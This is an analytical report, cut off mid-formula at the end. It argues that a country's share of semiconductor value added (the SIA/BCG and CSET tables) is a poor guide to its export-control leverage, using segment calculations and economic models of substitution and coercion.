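# Why a country's share of semiconductor value added is a poor guide to its chokepoint leverage

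## What value added counts and what leverage means

Semiconductors, or chips, are circuits printed on silicon that process and store data in nearly every electronic device. No country makes them alone. American firms design a large part of them, factories in Taiwan and South Korea print most of the advanced ones, and the machines in those factories come mainly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. This division of labour has made chips a tool of foreign policy, because a government can order firms that supply one stage to stop supplying a rival. The United States has done this to China several times. *When the Chips Are Down* (Bean and Ezell, 2021) describes an early case, in which the Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei, a Chinese telecoms firm, of chips made in foreign factories with American technology. Later rules have aimed mainly at AI chips, which are processors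 that train or run AI models and are packaged with high-bandwidth memory.

People often compare American and Chinese strength in semiconductors using tables of value-added shares. In the best-known tables, the United States has 38 or 39 percent of the world industry and China has between 6 and 11 percent. These figures measure shares of income, not the power to keep AI chips from others. How well they indicate that power depends first on what the tables count.

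### How an AI chip gets made

An AI chip begins as a specification, a list of what the processor must do. Engineers at a design firm such as Nvidia turn the specification into a scheme of connected components, then into a physical layout, and check that a chip with this layout would behave as intended. The layout holds billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software rather than drawing it by hand. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, called core IP.

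Nvidia has no chip factories. Like other "fabless" firms, it sends its layouts to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan is the largest foundry company, with 72.3 percent of the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*. Other companies, including Intel and the big memory makers, both design and make chips. Their accounts do not separate the two activities, which complicates the analysis later in this report.

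Fabrication starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon. One machine lays a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist. Etching tools carve that pattern into the film below, or implanters drive foreign atoms into it to change its electrical properties, and a polishing tool flattens the surface for the next layer. A chip can have dozens of layers. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021) estimate that the whole process takes 400 to 1,400 steps over 12 to 20 weeks and uses as many as 300 materials and more than 50 types of equipment. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells.

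The finished wafer goes to assembly, packaging and testing. For an ordinary chip this means sawing the wafer into pieces, wiring each piece to a frame, sealing it in a case and checking that it works, and it is the cheapest and least skilled part of the chain. AI chips are an exception because the packager has to join stacks of high-bandwidth memory, made by SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, to the processor closely enough for the two to exchange data at great speed. TSMC does much of this work itself, with a process it calls CoWoS.

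### Income after purchases

Each of these activities is a segment with its own value added. *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), a chart from NCSES, the statistics office of the US National Science Foundation, uses the standard definition of value added, which is the value of what an industry produces minus what it pays for energy, materials and services from outside. If a foundry sells $100 of processed wafers and paid $30 for blank wafers, chemicals and electricity, it has added $70. That $70 covers wages, taxes, wear on the machines, and profit.

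The subtraction prevents double counting, and it makes a large difference. American companies had 53.4 percent of world chip sales in 2025, or $425 billion, according to IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*. But when Nvidia sells a processor, the whole price counts as an American sale, including the part Nvidia pays TSMC. Value added credits that part to Taiwan. Trade statistics have the same defect as sales, though they rank a different country first. China, Taiwan and South Korea account for about half of all exports of finished chips, according to Hillrichs and Wölfl's *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2025), because a chip's export value includes the value of everything that went into it. Hillrichs and Wölfl had to leave design out of their analysis because they lacked detailed data on trade in services.

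So value added is the best of the three for its purpose, but it includes profit, which depends on what a firm can charge. Between 2016 and 2019, fabless firms had a gross margin of 50 percent, foundries 40 percent and independent packaging firms 17 percent, according to Varas and colleagues. Higher margins raise a segment's share of the industry's value added, whether or not its customers would find it harder to replace than other segments.

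### Two sets of weights

The weights that most people quote come from two studies of the year 2019, which differ on which segment is the largest. Varas and colleagues wrote one for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' lobby, together with Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) wrote the other, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

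| Segment | SIA/BCG weight (%) | CSET weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 50 | 29.8 |
| Fabrication | 24 | 38.4 |
| Equipment | 11 | 17.3 (fabrication tools 14.9, assembly tools 2.4) |
| Assembly, packaging and testing | 6 | 9.6 |
| Materials | 5 | 2.5 (wafers only) |
| Design software and core IP | 4 | 2.4 |

BCG used company accounts and estimates of market size to arrive at $290 billion of value added on $412 billion of chip sales. The 50 percent share for design is less certain than it looks, because the same publication also gives 53 percent and, in the exhibit that breaks the industry down by country, 56 percent. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), which updates the figures to 2022, gives 56 percent again, and every other segment also has the same share as in the 2019 country exhibit, to the percentage point. It seems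 more likely that BCG carried the weights over than that they all stayed the same through three years of shortage and boom. Isaacs (2025), giving evidence to the US Senate's finance committee for the SIA, still said that design accounts for the majority of the industry's value added.

The calculation by Khan and colleagues shows how much any such figure depends on assumptions. They started with what customers paid for semiconductors in 2019, which was $444.5 billion. Of this, $106.6 billion went to fabless firms, $251.8 billion to companies that both design and fabricate, and $86.1 billion to makers of simpler devices such as sensors and single transistors. They then had to divide the total among design, fabrication and assembly, but the companies that both design and fabricate don't publish that split, so they estimated it from firms that do only one job. Foundries took in $70.0 billion,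 of which fabless customers paid 85 percent, or $59.5 billion. Fabless firms therefore spent about 56 cents of each dollar of sales on fabrication. Applying the same ratio to all the other companies added $188.6 billion, bringing fabrication to $248.1 billion. For assembly, Khan and colleagues scaled up the revenue of independent packaging firms to get $53.4 billion. They assigned the remaining $143.0 billion to design.

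The next step was to subtract purchased inputs. Design firms bought $6.8 billion of design software and $3.9 billion of core IP, which leaves them $132.3 billion, or 29.8 percent of the market. Fabricators bought $66.4 billion of tools, $10.9 billion of wafers and $19.0 billion of other materials, which leaves $151.8 billion, or 34.1 percent. The published weight for fabrication is 38.4 percent because Khan and colleagues had no country shares for the other materials and added them back in. They did the same with packaging materials, which raised assembly from 5.8 to 9.6 percent. So about a tenth of what the CSET table counts as fabrication's value added is chemicals and gases that fabricators bought from other firms.

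This method calculates design's share as what remains after fabrication and assembly, so any error in those two estimates carries over to design. If the combined companies spent a tenth less on fabrication than the foundry ratio implies, about four points of weight would move from fabrication to design. That shift would not close the gap with BCG, but it shows how imprecise the figures are.

The treatment of tools departs further from textbook practice. National accounts treat a lithography machine as an investment because the factory will use it for many years, so they don't subtract its price from the factory's value added in the year of purchase. Khan and colleagues do subtract it, as they would the price of a consumable such as acid. This is reasonable because it makes their segments add up exactly to chip sales, without double counting. Leaving the tools in, as national accounts would,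 raises the share of fabrication itself from 34 to about 42 percent and lowers that of design from 30 to about 25 percent (calculated for this report from the CSET figures). The method also counts toolmakers' entire sales as value added, although they buy many of their inputs from other companies. One of ASML's EUV machines has about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers, according to Varas and colleagues.

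Both sets of weights are also old. The American share that IPMI reports implies that chip sales nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, and AI was a main cause. Equipment seems to have kept pace with chip sales. The industry association SEMI put equipment sales at $135 billion in 2025, about 17 percent of that year's implied chip sales, which is close to the proportion in the CSET figures for 2019. Design and memory may not have kept pace in the same way.

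### From segments to countries

A country's value-added share is a weighted average of its market shares in each segment. Khan and colleagues assign each firm to the country where it is headquartered. The calculation for Europe follows.

| Segment | CSET weight (%) | Europe's market share (%) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication tools | 14.9 | 23 | 3.43 |
| Fabrication | 38.4 | 8 | 3.07 |
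| Design | 29.8 | 10 | 2.98 |
| Assembly, packaging and testing | 9.6 | 5 | 0.48 |
| Core IP | 0.9 | 43 | 0.39 |
| Wafers | 2.5 | 14 | 0.35 |
| Assembly tools | 2.4 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Design software | 1.5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | 100 | | 10.84 |

Europe accounts for 11 percent of semiconductor value added, and fabrication tools contribute 3.4 points of that. Those 3.4 points include ASML's EUV lithography machines, which no other company makes. The contribution would be the same if Europe's 23 percent of the tool market consisted entirely of machines that buyers could also get from Japan or California. European chip factories contribute nearly as much, 3.1 points, although Europe had no capacity for the most advanced chips in 2019.

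A better estimate of what design or equipment is worth might bring the country shares closer to the distribution of power. To test this, the right-hand columns below give an original calculation that combines the CSET market shares with the SIA/BCG weights. It merges the two kinds of tools in proportion to their CSET weights, does the same for design software and core IP, and applies the country shares for wafers to all materials.

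| Country or region | CSET weights (%) | SIA/BCG weights, own calculation (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38.4 | 40.8 | +2.4 |
| South Korea | 16.1 | 16.4 | +0.3 |
| Japan | 14.3 | 14.1 | −0.2 |
| Taiwan | 12.3 | 10.2 | −2.2 |
| Europe | 10.8 | 10.8 | 0.0 |
| China | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Others | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |

(The first column is recomputed from rounded market shares, which is why the United States has 38.4 where Khan and colleagues print 39. Some changes look off by a tenth for the same reason.)

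Moving twenty points of weight into design changes no country's total share by as much as three points, because most countries have similar shares of design and fabrication, the two heaviest segments. Japan has 10 percent of each, so its total doesn't depend on which counts for more. The United States gains because it has 47 percent of design and 33 percent of fabrication, while Taiwan loses because its share of fabrication is larger than its share of design. Europe's total does not change, but the equipment part, which includes ASML, shrinks by more than a third while the design part grows to offset it. Adjusting the weights will not fix the problems with using value-added shares as a guide to leverage.

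### Headquarters or location

The choice of where to book the income makes a much bigger difference. TSMC runs two factories in mainland China, and their output belongs to Taiwan in a count by headquarters but to China in a count by location. The sums involved are substantial, since half of the ten largest chipmakers operating in China in 2017 were foreign, as Khan and colleagues note. Design has the same ambiguity. Varas and colleagues estimate that a fifth of the world's chip design engineers work in India, many of them for foreign companies, and a count by headquarters gives India almost no credit for their work.

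Khan and colleagues count by headquarters throughout and give China a 6 percent share for 2019. The SIA/BCG tables count design, software, equipment and materials by headquarters, but fabrication and assembly by location. They give China 9 percent in 2019 and 11 percent in 2022. Tung was still reprinting the 2022 table in June 2026. Bean and Ezell give China a much higher share, 31 percent of the industry's value added in 2016 ($120 billion), up from 8 percent in 2001. They put the United States at 22 percent ($83 billion) and Japan at 8 percent in 2016.

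The 6 percent and 31 percent figures measure different things. The Bean and Ezell figure counts production where it takes place, and it covers a wider industry. If $120 billion is 31 percent, the world total was about $387 billion, a third more than BCG found for chips alone three years later. NCSES's own series, which now runs to 2024, shows how a wider category can raise the total. It counts all electronic components and boards as semiconductor manufacturing, so a factory that makes plain circuit boards is included alongside TSMC. Other statistics use even wider categories. *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts China at 24.9 percent of world output in computers and electronics.

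To estimate roughly how much of the gap is due to location alone, we can replace the CSET table's headquarters shares in fabrication and assembly with BCG's location shares for the same year. China's share then rises from 6 to about 12 percent, and the United States' falls from 38 to about 28. This too is a new calculation, and a crude one, because the BCG shares measure factory capacity and treat all capacity as equally valuable. Counting two segments by location instead of headquarters thus changes the American share four times as much as the whole change of weights did.

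Counting value added by location is useful to a labour ministry that wants to know where the jobs are, and counting it by ownership is useful to an investor who wants to know who receives the profits. Neither count is enough for someone interested in coercion, who needs to know which government a factory would have to obey if it received contradictory orders.

Another limitation of all these tables is that they cover the entire industry. According to Varas and colleagues, only 2 percent of the world's fabrication capacity in 2019 was for chips below 10 nanometres, the advanced grades that include AI processors. (The nanometre figure once described the size of a transistor part and is now a label for successive generations.) The other 98 percent made older processors, memory, sensors and chips for cars and washing machines. China had 16 percent of total capacity but no capacity below 10 nanometres.

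### What leverage is

Leverage is the loss that a state can credibly threaten to impose on a target by withholding something, net of the loss to itself. The target's total loss is roughly its monthly loss multiplied by the months it needs to find, build and qualify another source, less whatever it can cover from stocks. The state's own loss is mostly lost sales, plus any harm from retaliation. The threat is credible only if the state can make its suppliers comply and looks willing to bear its own losses.

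Two inputs with the same value added can give very different leverage. Suppose a factory buys a chemical for $1 million a month, loses $50 million a month without it, and needs ten months to replace the supplier. An embargo would cost the factory $500 million and the supplier's country $10 million in sales, but the chemical would appear in value-added tables as at most $1 million a month. If the factory could switch suppliers in a week, that figure would be the same, but the leverage would be close to nothing. A chokepoint is an input that the target needs, that one state or coalition controls, and that nobody can soon replace. Khan and colleagues identify chokepoints separately from their value-added table, using signs such as how few firms make an item.

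People often confuse leverage with market power, which is a firm's ability to keep its price well above its cost. The two tend to occur together, since both are strongest where buyers have no alternative. But companies use market power to charge more, while states use leverage by blocking sales, usually over the company's objections. An irreplaceable supplier may also charge modestly, perhaps because it has only a few large customers or does not want to attract a rival. Its profits will then be ordinary and its value added small, even though its government has strong leverage.

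Leverage is also different from a country's own vulnerability. Varas and colleagues counted more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region had over 65 percent of the world market. BCG and the SIA meant these as risks, from earthquakes and power cuts as well as conflicts, though commentators sometimes read them as weapons. An earthquake can disrupt supply without giving any country something to bargain with. In 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the capacity below 10 nanometres and South Korea had the remaining 8. This was a grave vulnerability for the United States, the country with the largest value-added share in every table that counts by headquarters. It did not cancel American leverage over China. It also did not by itself give Taiwan much leverage over the United States, because Taiwan's factories run on American tools and serve American customers, and Taiwan would have had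 to ruin its own main industry to carry out a threat to cut off supply.

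## The case for reading leverage from value-added shares

A reader who sees value-added shares of 38 or 39 percent for the United States and 6 percent for China will probably conclude that Washington could cut off China's chip supply and Beijing could do little in return. This is a reasonable first guess, but few people who study the supply chain defend all of it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) links market share to national strength. In May 2026 it asked American trade officials to design any intervention to preserve and increase the US industry's share of world chip sales, according to Opportimes (2026). As the industry's lobby, the SIA would want this whether or not the share gave Washington any hold over other countries, and it does not claim that it does. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes closer to analysing chokepoints.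 It describes design software as critical, though world spending on it was only $8.27 billion in 2021. Three firms had about 70 percent of that market, and only American firms sold the full range of tools for cutting-edge chips. Khan and colleagues supply the country totals, but they look for leverage item by item. The strong version of the view that value-added shares indicate leverage therefore has to be assembled from these sources, with some economics added.

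### Sales pay for research

Developing a new processor or machine costs about the same whether the firm sells a thousand or a million of them. A firm with large sales can therefore spend more on the next generation while charging each customer less for it, and rivals with smaller markets fall further behind with each generation. A wider technical lead adds to leverage because the target needs longer to replace the supplier.

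Figures for research and development spending fit this argument. American chip firms spent a record $76.8 billion on R&D in 2025, according to the SIA's annual report, which its director of market research summarised for IPMI. That is 18 percent of their sales. Khan and colleagues give $39.8 billion for American firms in 2019 and $2.6 billion for Chinese firms in 2018, a fifteenfold gap. The American firms spent about twice as large a share of their sales on R&D (16.4 percent against 8.3), and the rest of the gap came from their much larger sales.

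But a supplier only has to outspend its own rivals, and the industry total does not show which suppliers do. Nvidia's research budget, for example, does not extend any supplier's lead in photoresist. A small segment's sales can also be enough to fund a lead. Vendors of design software and core IP spend 30 to 40 percent of their revenue on research, and toolmakers 10 to 15 percent, according to SIA's *Written Comments from the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2021), a submission to the US Commerce Department.

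A more awkward problem is that research funding depends on continued sales. Just over 70 percent of the American industry's revenue in 2025 came from foreign customers, according to Opportimes' *How important is the semiconductor industry in the United States?* (2026). At the 2025 ratio of research spending to sales, every $10 billion of lost sales would reduce research spending by $1.8 billion. The SIA warned in 2021 that trade restrictions could close off important markets and leave the industry too small to sustain its research, and it asked the government to avoid broad controls that other countries did not share. On this reasoning, a state that used its leverage heavily would weaken it.

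So far, that warning has not come true in total sales. SIA's *New Report Highlights Strength of U.S. Semiconductor Industry and Continued Challenges* (2021) put the American share of world sales at 47 percent. By 2025 the share had risen to 53.4 percent, the highest since 1984, even though Washington had tightened its controls on sales to China. The AI boom may have masked a real loss, because firms that could not sell to Chinese buyers found others. A slump would be a harder test of whether the American share can hold up under the controls.

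### Many inputs at once

A country with a large share usually has firms in many segments, so its government can withhold several inputs together, and a target that replaces one of them still lacks the others. According to Khan and colleagues, American firms, for example, had 96 percent of design software, 52 percent of core IP, 47 percent of design and 44 percent of fabrication tools in 2019. Wafers were the only one of the eight segments counted in which American firms had no share.

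However, a country's total share doesn't show this breadth well. South Korea has 16 percent of the industry's value added and Japan has 14 percent. Korean firms earn theirs mainly from chips, with 22 percent of fabrication and 19 percent of design, and make only 2 percent of the world's fabrication tools. Japanese firms have just 10 percent of fabrication and of design, but they have 29 percent of fabrication tools, 44 percent of assembly tools and 56 percent of wafers. Despite its smaller total, Japan could withhold tools and wafers that other countries' factories need to make chips at all, whereas South Korea could withhold chips, especially memory.

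A partial share of a market also does not by itself let a country cut off a target's supply. A target that loses its American toolmakers can buy from the firms with the other 56 percent of the market, unless the American firms make tools that nobody else sells. A country could in principle have a fifth of every segment and be unable to cut off supply in any of them.

### Profit as a sign of dependence

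Economists have a formal reason to expect high profits where customers have no alternative. A firm that maximises its profit sets its price P so that

(P − c) / P = 1 / e

where c is the cost of making one more unit and e is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The economist Abba Lerner proposed the left-hand side as a measure of monopoly power in 1934. If buyers can easily go elsewhere, e is large and the margin is small. A margin of 20 percent implies that e is 5, and a margin of 75 percent implies that it is about 1.3. Value added includes profit, so a country full of irreplaceable suppliers ought to have a high value-added share. If that were reliably so, the tables would measure leverage after all, though crudely.

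Company accounts only partly support reading leverage from value added. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of goods, was about 75 percent in its financial year 2025, and TSMC's was about 56 percent in 2024. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) reports 57.5 percent for ASML in the third quarter of 2026. All three firms have high margins and are hard to replace, but Nvidia has the highest margin even though it is easier to replace than ASML. Nvidia's customers can buy from AMD or design their own processors, as Google does, though switching takes time and requires rewriting a lot of software. A chipmaker that cannot buy from ASML has no other source of EUV machines. Part of the difference in margins comes from accounting, because companies calculate gross margin before subtracting research, which is a design firm's main in-house expense.

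ASML's margin also moves for reasons that have little to do with how replaceable its machines are. The margin beat the company's forecast in that quarter mainly because customers paid for upgrades to machines they already owned, Huxiu reports. ASML has also agreed on higher prices with its main customers for its most important products, starting in 2027 and taking full effect in 2028. It was the only seller of EUV machines before those negotiations and still is, but it had been charging less than it could, which Lerner's formula assumes firms do not do.

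Shortages also raise profits. Samsung's operating profit in the same quarter rose roughly eightfold from a year earlier, while memory prices were rising. A shortage makes every supplier harder to replace for a while, so the extra profit is some evidence of leverage, but that profit should fade as new factories open.

Sole suppliers of cheap materials are hard to compare with Nvidia and TSMC because many are divisions of large chemical companies, whose accounts combine one irreplaceable product with many ordinary ones. Segment totals allow a rough comparison of value added, though not of profit. Materials suppliers sold about $52 billion of goods to chip factories and packagers in 2019, according to figures in the SIA submission. BCG's 5 percent weight for materials implies $14.5 billion of value added, or 28 cents per dollar of sales. The same calculation for equipment gives 40 to 50 cents,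 depending on the sales estimate.

Just four companies supplied more than 90 percent of the ultra-pure polysilicon used to make wafers, yet materials score low on value added. This is partly because products such as bonding wire and lead frames contain a lot of metal that their makers have to buy. Those purchases lower a supplier's value added but don't affect how long its customers would need to replace it. So a high margin is fair evidence that buyers lack alternatives, but they may also lack them when value added is low.

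Even a perfect measure of e would describe only how a firm's customers as a whole respond to a small rise in price. An embargo cuts one customer off entirely, and that customer may be better or worse able to cope than the average.

### What the 92 percent assumes

The combined share of the United States and its allies looks like the best evidence that value-added shares indicate leverage. Khan and colleagues attribute 92 percent of the industry's value added to the United States, Japan, Europe, Taiwan and South Korea, and 6 percent to China. They also judge that the United States and its allies are together internationally competitive in every segment. This seems to match the balance of power, since the coalition can withhold its most advanced machines from China, which has no comparable machines to withhold in return.

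Adding up a coalition's shares treats its members as one seller, which is misleading if any of them stays out. American, Japanese and European firms together had 96 percent of fabrication tools in 2019. Without Japan the figure falls to 67 percent, but that 29-point drop doesn't measure how much leverage the coalition would lose, because the loss depends on the tool. If both American and Japanese firms make a tool, the loss could be close to total, because the target would buy from Japan as soon as the Japanese firms had expanded their output. For an EUV machine, Japan's absence would not change who can sell the finished product.

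Whether the members act together depends partly on what it costs them. Hoover Institution's *US Allies, Partners, and Friends* (2023) warns that allied unity on export controls will not last if it is only a continuing cost to firms that do business with China. The 92 percent figure does not measure that cost, and it would be the same if every ally refused to take part.

It also counts firms by headquarters, though their factories may be elsewhere. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) describes an SIA study that found American chipmakers buy 95 percent of their equipment and materials from companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan. Only 68 percent is made in those places. American chipmakers spend about $27 billion a year on these goods, so about $7 billion worth comes from companies based in those places but is made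 in other countries, whose governments could hold up the shipments.

China's 6 percent share of value added doesn't include raw materials. Khan and colleagues rate these among China's strengths, but their value-added table has no row for them. A Chinese export ban on a raw material would therefore draw on a strength that the 6 percent doesn't count.

### The leverage of a large customer

Buyers can withhold purchases too. According to SEMI, China bought $49.3 billion of chip equipment in 2025, which was 36 percent of the world total and more than any other region bought. North America bought $10.9 billion. These purchases don't raise China's value-added share, so a country can be an industry's most important customer even when its own firms play little part in it.

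China accounted for about €2.7 billion of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026, or 23 percent, behind Taiwan at €3.7 billion and South Korea at €3.6 billion, Huxiu reports. How much Beijing could extract by threatening to stop those purchases depends on whether ASML could sell the machines to someone else. At present it probably could. Its managers expect demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and long-term advance payments from customers have grown from €3.4 billion to €9.3 billion since the start of 2026. If China stopped buying and ASML found other buyers for three quarters of the machines, ASML would lose under €0.7 billion a quarter, about 6 percent of sales.

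The rest of the equipment market is just as tight. Toolmakers worldwide billed a record $48.84 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly as much as China spent in all of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). SEMI expects China to remain the largest buyer through 2028 but with slower growth, according to China Money Network's *China Leads Growth Surge in Global Semiconductor Equipment Sales* (2026). If demand elsewhere collapsed, a Chinese threat to withhold the same orders would carry much more weight.

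A boycott would also hurt Chinese chipmakers, who need these tools, so the threat becomes credible only as Chinese toolmakers improve. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese lithography firms had not made significant progress, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). But he has an incentive to reassure shareholders, who have been more worried. In late July, shares of ASML and other toolmakers briefly fell about 7 percent on a rumour of a Chinese breakthrough in DUV lithography.

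China may get more leverage from its purchases without a boycott. A company that earns a quarter of its revenue there has good reason to lobby its own government against export controls, and that government has good reason to listen. Such lobbying reduces the coalition's leverage even before China makes a threat.

### Staying power

Value-added shares are more useful for judging how long a state could keep up a cut-off. A large industry can absorb a loss that would hurt a small one. ASML, which dominates the Dutch chip industry, is selling about €11 billion a year to China, nearly a quarter of its revenue. A loss of that size would be roughly 3 percent of American chip firms' 2025 sales.

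A very high share is also decent evidence of breadth, though shares like Japan's and South Korea's are not. Under the CSET weights, a country could reach the American total only by monopolising the world's fabrication or by holding strong positions in several segments, as the United States does. If China learned to make one of the inputs that American firms supply, Washington would still have others to withhold, and those firms would still have large research budgets to stay ahead. If two states controlled equally irreplaceable inputs, the one with the larger share could probably hold out longer. One has to find out separately which inputs are irreplaceable.

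## The case that leverage comes from inputs nobody else can supply

Spending on an input is a good guide to the harm from losing a little of it. Economists know this as Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten proved in 1978 for economies with efficient markets. If a producer becomes slightly less productive, national output falls by

percentage fall in output = λ × percentage fall in the producer's productivity

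where λ is the producer's sales divided by GDP. An industry with sales worth 2 percent of GDP that turns out 1 percent less from the same inputs costs the economy 0.02 percent of its output. It makes no difference what the industry produces. Buyers go on buying an input until the last unit is worth only what they pay for it, so losing that unit costs them about its price.

Hulten's theorem weights suppliers by their sales, not their value added. Even for a small disruption, a value-added table therefore gives materials suppliers less than a third of the weight that the theorem would.

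An embargo is a large disruption, and the units before the last one can be worth far more than their price. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of American GDP, so by Hulten's theorem equal shocks to them would do equal harm, yet a large loss of electricity would plainly be much worse. They add a correction for large shocks. In the simplest case, where workers cannot move between industries, it is

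Δ log Y ≈ λ Δ log A + ½ λ(1 − λ)(1 − 1/θ)(Δ log A)²

Here Y is output, A is the producer's productivity, and θ is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio in which buyers use two goods when their relative price changes by 1 percent. The term before the plus sign is Hulten's theorem, and the term after it is a correction. If θ is 1, the correction is zero and the theorem holds for shocks of any size. If θ is below 1, the price of a scarce good rises faster than its quantity falls, so its share of spending grows and each further unit lost reduces output by more than the one before. The correction grows without limit as θ approaches 0. For their model of the American economy, Baqaee and Farhi set the elasticity between different intermediate inputs at 0.001, in line with earlier estimates.

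"The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks: Beyond Hulten's Theorem" also applies the correction to the oil shocks of the 1970s. From 1973 to 1980, world crude production fell a cumulative 13 percent below its trend. Oil was 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's theorem implies a loss of 0.23 percent of world output. But oil's share had risen to 7.6 percent by 1979, and averaging the two shares gives a loss of 0.61 percent. Nobody could have calculated the second figure in 1972, because it depends on how far the share rose during the crisis. Value-added tables have the same limitation, since their shares come from years when supplies were flowing.

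Still, the correction multiplied the loss by only 2.6. Oil buyers had lost about an eighth of the supply they expected, and the case that cheap inputs can be chokepoints depends on a much more extreme shortage.

### An input worth a thousandth of the cost

Suppose a factory spends $1 on a chemical for every $1,000 of chips it makes, has no substitute for it, and then loses its entire supply. The factory makes no chips and loses $1,000 of output, but it can also stop buying other materials and electricity. If those purchases came to $300, the remaining loss is $700 in wages, idle machines and lost profit, or 700 times the supplier's lost sales. Stretching Hulten's theorem to cover this case would put the loss at about $1. If the chemical cost $10 per $1,000 of output, losing it would do the same damage, but the ratio would be only 70.

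This argument depends on the input having no substitute and on the whole supply being lost. The table below relaxes both conditions for an input that makes up 0.1 percent of costs. The calculation is original and uses the standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution.

| Share of the input withdrawn (%) | Output lost at elasticity 1 (%) | Output lost at elasticity 0.05 (%) | Output lost at elasticity 0 (%) |
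|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 28 | 50 |
| 90 | 0.23 | 86 | 90 |
| 99 | 0.46 | 99 | 99 |

Compared with an elasticity of substitution of zero, an elasticity of 0.05 reduces the damage from a 20 percent cut by a factor of nearly sixty, but it hardly reduces the damage from a 90 percent cut. A state that can withhold a fifth of a cheap input therefore has little leverage unless substitution is impossible, while a state that can withhold nearly all of it has a great deal even if some substitution is possible.

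The same arithmetic was central to a public argument in Germany, which bought about 55 percent of its gas from Russia before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy by giving up Russian gas. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, calculate that losing 20 percent of the country's gas would reduce output by 20 percent at an elasticity of 0, but by only 2.7 percent at 0.05. Because gas is a small part of total costs, even a slight ability to substitute for it greatly reduces the loss.

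Russia halted flows through its main pipeline to Germany in August 2022. German gas consumption fell by about 20 percent, but GDP shrank by only 0.4 percent in the last quarter of that year and then stagnated. The economy clearly did not collapse, although actual growth is not a clean measure of the cut-off's effect. Moll and his co-authors are not neutral judges, because they helped to write the forecast that these figures seem to support. Geerolf (2023) argues in *The "Baqaee-Farhi Approach" and a Russian Gas Embargo* that the forecast's method was strongly biased towards small effects.

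The German case is weaker evidence against chokepoints than it looks. Germany lost more than half of its gas supply but cut its consumption by only a fifth, because it could replace Russian gas with equally usable gas from other countries. In the table, this moved it from the 50 percent row to the 20 percent row. A factory that depends on a single supplier can't replace what it loses, and the input's small share of its costs will not protect it from the shortage.

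### Control of almost all the supply

Buyers usually find it much easier to switch between suppliers of the same input than between different inputs. A chip factory cannot use extra etching gas in place of photoresist, but it may be able to buy its photoresist from another company. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, provide a measure of leverage that allows for both. It starts from the bundle of foreign versions of an input that a country buys. If suppliers with a share w of that bundle withdraw, its price rises by the factor

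(1 / (1 − w))^(1 / (s − 1))

where s is the elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers and is above 1. In their model, the price of the bundle raised to the power 1 − s is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each term's share of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. Taking out a share w leaves 1 − w of the sum, and undoing the power gives the formula.

The factor measures how much more the buyer must spend to get the same use from the remaining suppliers' products, which suit the buyer less well. Those suppliers do not raise their prices in this model.

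| Share withdrawn, w (%) | Price factor at s = 6 | Price factor at s = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85 | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95 | 1.82 | 47 |
| 99 | 2.51 | 367 |

Clayton and his co-authors use an elasticity of substitution of 6 for goods in general and 1.78 for financial services. Neither figure describes a chip input, and 1.78 serves here only as an example of an input that is hard to replace. At 1.78, a state that increases its control from 85 to 95 percent quadruples the factor by which its withdrawal would multiply prices. At 6, the same increase raises that factor by only a quarter.

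The measure is very sensitive to s. At 95 percent control, the price factor is 4.5 if s is 3, 20 if s is 2, and 400 if s is 1.5. Clayton and colleagues describe this elasticity as notoriously difficult to estimate, so the formula is better for ranking inputs than for forecasting losses. The uncertainty about s matters less when one state controls the entire foreign supply, because the factor is then infinite for any s. Leverage then depends on whether the target can make the input at home or do without it. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) applies this reasoning to ASML, noting that withholding its lithography machines is a powerful threat only as long as China cannot buy or build close substitutes.

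### What the cost share still does

The rest of the formula converts the price of one bundle into a loss for the whole economy. It accounts for how much of the input the target buys abroad and how well home production can replace imports. With s at 6 and the other values Clayton and colleagues use, a country that makes half of an input at home and loses every foreign supplier would pay about 1.4 times as much for it. The formula then weights the result by the input's share of total costs and converts the higher costs into lower profits, with each extra 1 percent on costs reducing profits by about 4 percent.

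For an input that the target buys entirely abroad, the version they use for their main estimates reduces to

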